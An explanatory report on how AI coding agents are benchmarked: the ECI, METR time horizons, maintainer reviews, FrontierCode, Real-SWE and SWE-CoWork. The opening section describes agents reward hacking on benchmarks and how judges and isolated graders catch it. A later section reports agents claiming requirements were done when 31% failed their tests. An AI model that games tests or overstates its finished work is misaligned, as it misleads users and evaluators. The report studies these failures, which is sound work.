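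Agents may use the internet to install software and read documentation. They may even search for the solution, as long as they find nothing and then do the work themselves. On FrontierCode, another part of the index, a program first scans the record for signs of cheating, such as a visit to the original pull request. Clear cases score zero, and a language model judges the doubtful ones.

Artificial Analysis defines the reward hacking rate as the share of all attempts that passed but were then given a zero for cheating. Suppose an agent makes 198 attempts on Terminal-Bench, three for each task, and 120 pass. If the judge flags six of the passing attempts, the rate is 3%, and the agent's score drops from 60.6% to 57.6%. On a pass/fail benchmark, the rate equals the number of percentage points that cheating would have added to the score.

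A test by Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, suggests that this number can be large. On a version of SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.2% in an ordinary harness and 82.0% in a stricter one. Cursor found reward hacking far more common in newer models than in older ones, although OpenAI's models didn't show this increase. Cursor competes with the companies whose models it tested, but it reported that its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap between the two harnesses on SWE-bench Pro.

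There is some evidence that a language model can judge whether an agent has cheated. In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy and compared several ways of detecting it. A language model was highly effective in clear cases, and adding hidden tests helped very little.

Designers can also make cheating harder. In MirrorCode, the grader copies the agent's code to a separate machine that doesn't have the original program, so the agent's version can't call it. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

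### Combining benchmarks: the ECI and SWE-ECI

With so many benchmarks in use, two models may have few tests in common, and an old model may have taken only tests that new ones find trivial. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts them all on one scale. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three together from every available result. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability is 130 and GPT-5's is 150.

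A model with an ECI of 155 would be expected to score 27% on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.2, and one with an ECI of 165 would be expected to score 73%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and the same slope, they would be expected to score 99.3% and 99.9%. The hard benchmark separates the two models far more clearly, so it has more influence on their ECI. Epoch AI fits all the values together, so new results can shift the ECI of old models.

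The SWE-ECI uses only the software-engineering benchmarks, on the same scale. GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI when Epoch AI rated it, but not the highest SWE-ECI, as shown by Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*:

| Model | ECI | SWE-ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra led overall partly because of its record score of 170 in mathematics. These gaps are small. The best ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a three-point lead equals roughly eleven weeks of progress. For earlier models such as o3, the 90% confidence interval was about three points wide.

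An index can also hide large differences between benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra on the SWE-ECI but scored 17 points lower on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Someone choosing between them would do better to look at the benchmark closest to their own work, or to try both models on that work.

The newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places on the ECI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune models for particular benchmarks, which would raise their ECI without improving their other work as much.

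The ECI has no human reference point, so a score of 166 doesn't show whether a model is better or worse than a programmer. When Epoch AI launched the index, though, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures difficulty in hours of human work.

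## Measuring difficulty in human working time

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. For the best models, it rose from about 50 minutes in March 2025 to about a working week in November 2026. This rapid growth has held up under reanalysis so far, but the figure for any one model is much less certain and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

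### How a task gets its length

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon using 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take one minute to about 30 hours. The remaining seven are the RE-Bench research environments, which take eight hours each. The table gives examples.

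| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster on a graphics chip |

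Most of these times come from METR's contractors, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Because the contractors are new to each project, METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. One very slow person therefore affects the result less.

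Some tasks have no usable human time because no contractor tried them or too few succeeded. A researcher then estimates how long the task would take a person, sometimes after asking an expert. Researchers estimated the times for 29% of the 228 tasks METR was using in 2026, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026).

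A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could finish them in an hour. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where fixing one fault exposes another.

### From pass rates to a horizon

Each agent attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a curve for the probability P that the agent succeeds on a task that takes a person t minutes:

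P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h50 − log2 t)))

Here h50 is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h50, the two logarithms cancel and P is 50%. The logarithms are base 2, so their difference is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. An increase from one minute to two therefore counts the same as an increase from eight hours to 16.

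Suppose an agent has an h50 of 120 minutes and a β of 0.7. A 30-minute task must be doubled twice to reach 120 minutes, so the exponent is −0.7 × 2 = −1.4. P is then 1/(1 + 0.247), or about 80%, so the agent's 80% time horizon is about 30 minutes. Its chance of success is 67% on a one-hour task, 33% on a four-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. If β were 1.4 instead, the 80% horizon would be one hour and the 50% horizon would still be two hours.

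METR chooses the h50 and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most probable. Related tasks tend to give similar results, so METR gives less weight to each task in a large family. A family of 16 tasks counts only four times as much as a single unrelated task. METR computes the confidence interval by repeating the fit many times on random redraws of the families, tasks and attempts.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours. METR rejects the common reading that the agent can work on its own for that long. An agent can run for days and still fail a task, which does not raise its horizon.

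A long horizon doesn't mean that the agent is reliable. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, but its 80% horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes, according to METR. Many users would want a 99% horizon, but METR doesn't publish one because estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### The measurements since March 2025

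Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizons of successive leading models grew roughly exponentially, doubling about every seven months.

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced this set of tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days on the new tasks, compared with 165 days on the old ones. The faster growth came from re-estimating existing models. The estimate for the first GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 minutes, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes.

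METR also switched to a different harness for these tests. On the old tasks, the switch changed the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 minutes to 164 and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 270. Both differences are well within the confidence intervals.

On 3 March, METR corrected its fitting software, which had included a penalty on steep curves that made all the curves slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The model could do nearly all the tasks, so the results put only a weak upper limit on its ability.

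When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so the model's result is best read as "at least 16 hours". Epoch AI's database gives 17 hours 25 minutes for its best model, which is also above that limit, so the exact figure means little.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
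| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | January 2026 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | March 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | Beyond the reliable range | May 2026 |
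| GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | | November 2026, new tasks |

The January figures date from before the correction.

A doubling time of d days means that horizons grow by a factor of 2^(365/d) per year. Small differences in doubling time therefore become large differences in annual growth:

| Measurement | Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
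| Original tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Original tasks | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | Recent models | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports METR's results on a new set of tasks, TH2. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. It credits The Information for both figures.

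The two figures are consistent. The increase from 50 minutes to 40 hours is a factor of 48, or 5.6 doublings. The update came 20 months after the first paper, which works out to one doubling every 3.6 months. This is only a rough check, since the tasks at the two ends are different.

The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and the lengths of the new tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Measuring them would be expensive. People typically make about four attempts at each of METR's tasks, so a 40-hour task would take about 160 hours of paid expert work. If half the attempts failed, METR would have only two completion times to average. METR already relied on estimates for most long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, where it had measured human times for only five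 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The "work week" therefore depends heavily on researchers' judgment of how long people would need.

The update also tested models on research work that a computer can't easily grade. In one task, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Newsroom America reports that METR rates the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Evidently, a design can be above this bar without being useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

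Developers train models by reinforcement learning largely on problems with checkable answers, such as coding and maths. The time horizon is also measured on checkable tasks, so it may grow faster than models' ability to do other work. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) says that horizons measured on real work inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart.

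An older test had more favourable results. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether a task is novel or its environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But they were improving at about the same rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messy tasks. However, even the messiest of these tasks had an automatic grader, unlike choosing a research direction.

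### A handful of long tasks

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results. Time Horizon 1.1 has about 230 tasks to cover a range from one second to more than 20 hours of human working time, and none is longer than 30 hours. Near the top of the range, a model's measured horizon can depend on a few tasks.

This effect was especially large for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the 34 tasks whose descriptions or solutions are public. For most other models, the change was within 5% to 10%. Almost all of Opus 4.6's improvement over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench, which contributes only five tasks. Opus 4.5 had failed one of these every time and succeeded on another in a quarter of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded on both every time.

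This could have been a sign of contamination, so METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR also ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation, which the RE-Bench tasks require. The gain is probably real, but the model's horizon would have been much shorter on a suite with fewer optimisation tasks.

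### The shape of the curve

Agents sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial, and these failures can raise their measured horizon. When the curve is fitted, a failure carries a larger penalty the less likely the curve predicted it to be. The penalty is 0.7 units if the curve gave failure a 50% chance, and 6.9 units if it gave failure a 0.1% chance. Failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the fitted curve, because a flatter curve gives those tasks a higher chance of failure. With no very long tasks to constrain its other end, the flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length. For an agent that succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, the 50% horizon is 5.2 hours if the curve's slope, β, is 1, and 13.7 hours if β is 0.5.

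METR showed in March 2026 that improving a model's results can lower its 50% horizon. When it changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

METR then tried about ten other curves and fitting methods. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. As METR points out, these results generally stay inside its published confidence intervals, but this is partly because the intervals are wide. Of the alternatives, a simpler version of METR's own curve, with one β shared by all models, best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

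*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same method to mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. It calls the logistic curve a convenient form, not one based on a theory of how agents fail, and also tests an alternative in which success decays exponentially with human time. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes, exponential decay would put the 80% horizon at 39 minutes instead of 30. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order.

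Nguyen and Fithian question a more basic assumption, that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, replacing log2 t in the formula with a flexible function of log2 t called a spline. The spline must always rise, but it can be steep in some places and nearly flat in others. It is the same for all models, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI.

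The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for models than two-minute ones. A model could therefore raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 with little extra ability, but raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, required far more. The new curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did.

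Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, horizons rose from 3.5 minutes to an hour, across the whole flat stretch, so some of the doublings in those years may have reflected only small gains in ability. More recent growth, from one hour upwards, doesn't have this problem. These data don't yet show whether there is another flat stretch beyond 30 hours, where the newest models now are. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing plots of the conversion alongside horizons, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks.

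METR had already accepted part of this criticism. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, it wrote that some kind of spline would be better than its two-parameter curve. It had not used one partly because it wanted its methods to be easy to understand, and partly because the 80% horizon, for which the simple curve works worst, had begun as an afterthought. In March it tried splines, but it fitted a separate one to each model, and they predicted no better than the shared-slope curve. Nguyen and Fithian think their spline predicted better because all the models shared it.

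### Errors in the human times

METR's formula treats each task's human time as exact, but people vary a lot in how long they take. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Averaging four successful attempts would narrow this to a factor of about 1.6. Researchers' estimates are less accurate than single attempts, and 80% fall within a factor of four. A task they put at 40 hours might therefore take 10 hours or 160.

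Random variation in contractors' speed inflates the time horizons of the best models, because the listed times for the longest tasks are more likely to be too high than too low. A task listed at 20 hours may be a 10-hour task that went to a slow contractor, but the suite has few 40-hour tasks that a fast contractor could have finished in 20.

METR tested the size of this effect in two ways. First, it capped all task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%. Second, it added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to times without errors. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns against relying on that number and can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

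Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect and lowers horizons. If three people solve a task in two hours and three others give up after six, two hours underestimates how long the task takes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (29 November 2026), ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR had listed this among the reasonable changes it had not been able to make in March. The corrections for failed attempts and random errors might roughly offset each other, but neither analysis combines them.

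A systematic error would matter more, because if METR's contractors were all slower or all faster than typical professionals, every task length would be off in the same direction. ErnestScribbler calculated that an error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be 5 hours or 28 hours.

Who does the task can affect the measured time even more. Kwa and colleagues had both contractors and the project's maintainers fix issues from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. If that ratio held for all tasks, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of a maintainer's time. A company deciding what to hand over to an agent should therefore compare the horizon with the time a newcomer would need, not the time its own experienced staff would need.

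### How firm the doubling time is

An error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change the doubling time. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the trend line on the logarithmic chart is too high, but its slope is the same. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. At one doubling every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 would only mean that models reached a given horizon a little over four months earlier or later than the chart shows.

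Errors that grow with task length would change how fast time horizons appear to grow. For example, METR might have given its harder tasks to stronger contractors, whose fast times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. If horizons appear to grow from 1 hour to 32 hours in 18 months, they seem to have doubled five times, or once every 3.6 months. But if the 32-hour tasks would take an ordinary professional 64 hours, horizons doubled six times, or once every three months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias with the public data and has asked METR for the data to do so.

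The choice of tasks affects the estimated doubling time more than these statistical choices do. Replacing the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about 20%, although many of the tasks stayed the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. TH2 changes the tasks again, so the drop from 131 days to 3.6 months (about 110 days) isn't good evidence that progress has sped up.

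It is also uncertain whether growth is exponential. In its answers to common questions, METR says that an exponential curve fitted the data in its March 2025 paper much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps rising. METR has also seen no sign of a slowdown. But the comparison of curves covered only AI models released up to March 2025. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four statistical models fit the Time Horizon 1.1 results about equally well but give very different forecasts.

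## Code judged by maintainers and by whole assignments

Nearly all the results so far, including METR's time horizons, come from automatic graders. A maintainer reviewing a pull request also checks whether the change is in the right place, follows the project's conventions, and will make sense to the next person who reads it. The maintainer can therefore ask for more work on a change that passes every test.

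### METR's study with maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a study of how maintainers judged pull requests that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests for 95 issues. Five models wrote the pull requests; the oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

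The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would, in private copies of the projects as they were before each fix. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a change. They accepted each change or requested revisions, gave the main reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready to merge.

METR also mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them but rated them 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so many of the rejections were probably over small points on which reviewers differ.

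To allow for this noise, METR divides every merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The adjustment assumes that reviewers are equally strict with human and AI code. It could make the agents' scores slightly too low if some maintainers recognised the human fixes and judged them more leniently.

After the adjustment, the models' merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their automatic grader scores, compared with 34.9 points before it. The five models passed the tests on roughly 56% of the issues, so the unadjusted gap implies that maintainers would merge the models' changes for about 21% of the issues. That is a little over a third of the changes that passed, compared with about two thirds of the human fixes. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes, even allowing for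 noise.

METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any. The review was lenient in this respect, since a real project would usually require tests.

METR counted every change that failed the hidden tests as a rejection, which would be unfair to the agents if the tests often rejected good code. It had the maintainers review 31 of these changes, covering 27 issues, and found good code for only one issue. OpenAI's audit found overly narrow tests in about a tenth of Verified's tasks, so the tests may reject good code more often than METR's small sample suggests, but they would have to do so much more often to close a gap of 24 points.

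### Why maintainers rejected the changes

METR sorted the rejections by main reason. Some changes didn't fix the reported problem, some fixed it but broke other code, and some worked but were too long or ignored the project's standards.

The kinds of failure shifted from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 got few more changes accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were milder, with poor code quality as the only complaint where the older model had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models on code quality, a difference that the test scores don't show.

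It is less clear whether the gap between test scores and merge rates is growing. The models' test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than their merge rates, but this could be chance, since the standard error was 5.5 points and there were only five models. When METR left out GPT-5, which had not led the benchmark at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores. METR calls the evidence for the trend weak.

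METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write code maintainers would merge. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, while a human contributor normally revises a change in response to comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, when the best scores on Verified were around 75%. The best scores have since reached 95%, and the study can't show how many of the additional passes a maintainer would accept.

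### A smaller study with larger changes

METR had tried a smaller version of this comparison in August 2025. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. For one issue, the agent had to write a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting characters such as a family emoji, which a computer stores in several pieces.

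The agent passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs. That is roughly what one would expect from a model with a time horizon of about an hour, so these issues were not unusually hard. METR's staff reviewed one run for each of 15 issues, including four runs that had passed the tests, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. With so few cases, the true share of mergeable changes could be as high as about 20%.

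| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

In this small sample, changes that passed the tests had about as many problems outside the core function as changes that failed. Every change had at least three of the five kinds of problem, so fixing one kind would not have made any of them mergeable.

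METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a test-passing change mergeable, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. For all 15 changes, the average was 42 minutes. A developer might still save time by starting from the agent's draft, if briefing the agent and reading its code took less than the remaining half hour or so. These estimates are rough, and the people who made them had not worked on the projects. METR thinks the unfinished work partly explains why experienced developers were slower with AI than without it in its trial earlier that year.

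The two studies aren't directly comparable. The human fixes in the March study changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 for the issues in the August study. The August projects also have unusually strict standards for documentation and testing, and many companies would accept code that doesn't meet them.

### FrontierCode

Reviewing hundreds of changes by hand is slow, and METR would have to repeat it for each new model. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tried to solve this by having maintainers write down their standards in advance. For its benchmark FrontierCode, released in June 2026, more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from the projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. The grading combines hidden tests with a rubric that covers correctness, the quality of the agent's own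 tests, style, and whether the change stays within scope.

The June scores depended heavily on the task set. Tech Stackups' *FrontierCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 led on the hardest set, Diamond, with 13.4%. The model scored 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended, the two larger sets, according to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026).

A newer version came out in October. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that its tasks come from 55% more projects, its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average, and it has 43% more "blocking" criteria. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted average of the criteria.

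| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from less than 11 points on version 1.1 to almost 28 on version 2.0, because the two leaders lost about 10 points each and most of the others lost more than 20.

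In version 2.0, Cognition puts more weight on what it calls thoroughness, which means attending to things the request doesn't mention but a careful programmer would notice. For instance, a user might report a bug that also exists in a similar part of the program nearby. An agent that fixes only the reported bug has done what the user literally asked. It would pass most benchmarks, because their instructions specify everything the tests check. As an example of such instructions, Cognition cites a Terminal-Bench task that requires the agent to make a graph-matching routine at least 5,000 times as fast as the original.

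A change can earn partial credit on FrontierCode without being ready to merge, so Claude Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% is not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. FrontierCode's standard may also be higher than the projects' own. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because Cognition's checks had found subtle faults in the original. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human fixes they reviewed. Without a similar figure for FrontierCode, it is hard to say how far 45.5% is below what a good human contributor would score.

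Cognition has a commercial interest here, since the results include one of its own coding models, SWE-2. The change of version, however, moved SWE-2 down from third to sixth among these eight models. Cognition also says that FrontierCode wrongly passes bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro does, but this figure comes from its own analysis of agents' runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, part of a series of reviews of other organisations' benchmarks, rates that version "Not enough info".

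### Real-SWE and the wording of requests

Most programmers are paid to work on private code, which, unlike open-source code, is full of rules specific to one business. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark the company built from private code licensed from other companies, including a consumer finance service and makers of AI sales software.

In a sample task, a billing service has been sending invoices without tax. Some of the businesses that use it set their own tax rate, some need the rate for the buyer's address from an outside tax service, and some charge no tax. Certain customers are exempt regardless of what the business does. If the tax service rejects an address, the invoice must still go out. The code must also report each settled sale to the tax service under the right invoice number. The instructions are one paragraph long, and the agent has to work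 out from the existing code where to make these changes.

| Model | Harness | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 16.2% |

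Real-SWE has only ten tasks, and each model attempts each one eight times. Fable 5.1 passed 31 of its 80 runs and GPT-6 Astra passed 27. A single task that one model always solves and another never does would change the gap between them by ten percentage points. The results suggest that leading models fail most attempts at this kind of work, but ten tasks are too few to rank models with similar scores. Real-SWE tests whether a change does what the business needs and doesn't use human reviewers, so a run that passes could still contain code that the company's engineers would send back.

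Real work is difficult partly because people describe it briefly. In *RealSWE*, a separate benchmark despite its name, Lee (2026) compared real requests to coding agents with the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and Pro. Of the real requests, 88% stated the problem with little or no further context, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. Rewriting 381 benchmark tasks to resemble real requests lowered the success rates of seven models by 6.4 points on average.

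Casual wording made little difference in Lee's tests, but leaving out what the program should do instead, and why the user wanted the change, hurt results significantly. A user can supply both in a sentence or two, so this part of the gap is easy to close. It is much smaller than the gap METR found between test results and maintainers' judgments.

### Assignments that depend on colleagues

A programmer in a company often starts with an incomplete request and has to get the rest from other people. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), from the young research company TokenWave AI, simulates this with 101 assignments, each in a different real code project. In each assignment, the agent joins an imaginary engineering organisation with 26 simulated coworkers, who have different knowledge and responsibilities.

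The agent receives a handoff note of about 200 words and has access to a project board, documents, chat histories and records of past changes. The requirements it needs are spread over six colleagues on average (Cornelißen, 2026, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*). The agent has to ask the right people, sort out contradictions, write and test the code, and hand it over with a note of its own. Private tests then check the result.

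The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes. But GPT-6 Astra completed only 8 of the 101 assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 only 7. The other nine models each completed at most one, according to the Russian technology site Linux.org.ru (2026).

Both figures can be true because one measures the share of tests passed and the other the share of assignments completed in full. An agent that passed six tests out of ten on every assignment would score 60% on tests and complete nothing. Even if failures were scattered at random, an agent with a 63% chance of passing each test would pass five out of five tests 10% of the time and six out of six 6% of the time.

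Random slips don't explain the results, however. When Lei and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the complete requirements at the start, the share of tests it passed rose by about 16 points, to roughly 79%. If its failures had been random, the number of assignments it completed should have risen from 8 to about 28, but it didn't change. The same happened with another model, Seed Evolving. The extra information evidently helped on assignments where at least one other part still failed, so missing information can't be the only obstacle.

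According to records of the runs, Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible for the matter but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague put off answering, agents often did not ask again. They also left some requirements unfinished after learning about them.

The errors in the agents' final reports cause users the most trouble, because 31% of the requirements that agents reported as complete failed their tests. To avoid passing on broken work, a user has to check every item reported as complete, including the 69% that are fine.

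Simulated colleagues may be easier or harder to deal with than real ones, so the 8% may not match the share of a real programmer's assignments that an agent could complete. But a similar gap appeared when the payments company Stripe tested agents, without simulated colleagues, on adding its payment system to other software. Faisal (2026) reports in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* that the average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

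### What happens when agents extend their own code

Bad code often causes little trouble until someone has to change it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having agents build a program and then extend it several times. The benchmark, which Snorkel AI helped fund, has 36 problems divided into 196 steps. At each step, the agent gets a new specification and the code from the step before, but no record of its earlier reasoning.

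In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. In four more steps, it adds support for two more programming languages, searches that take account of the code's structure, automatic corrections, and support for another three languages. If the agent writes the first version for Python alone, instead of keeping the language-specific parts separate, it will have to rewrite much of the code at the second step and again at the fifth.

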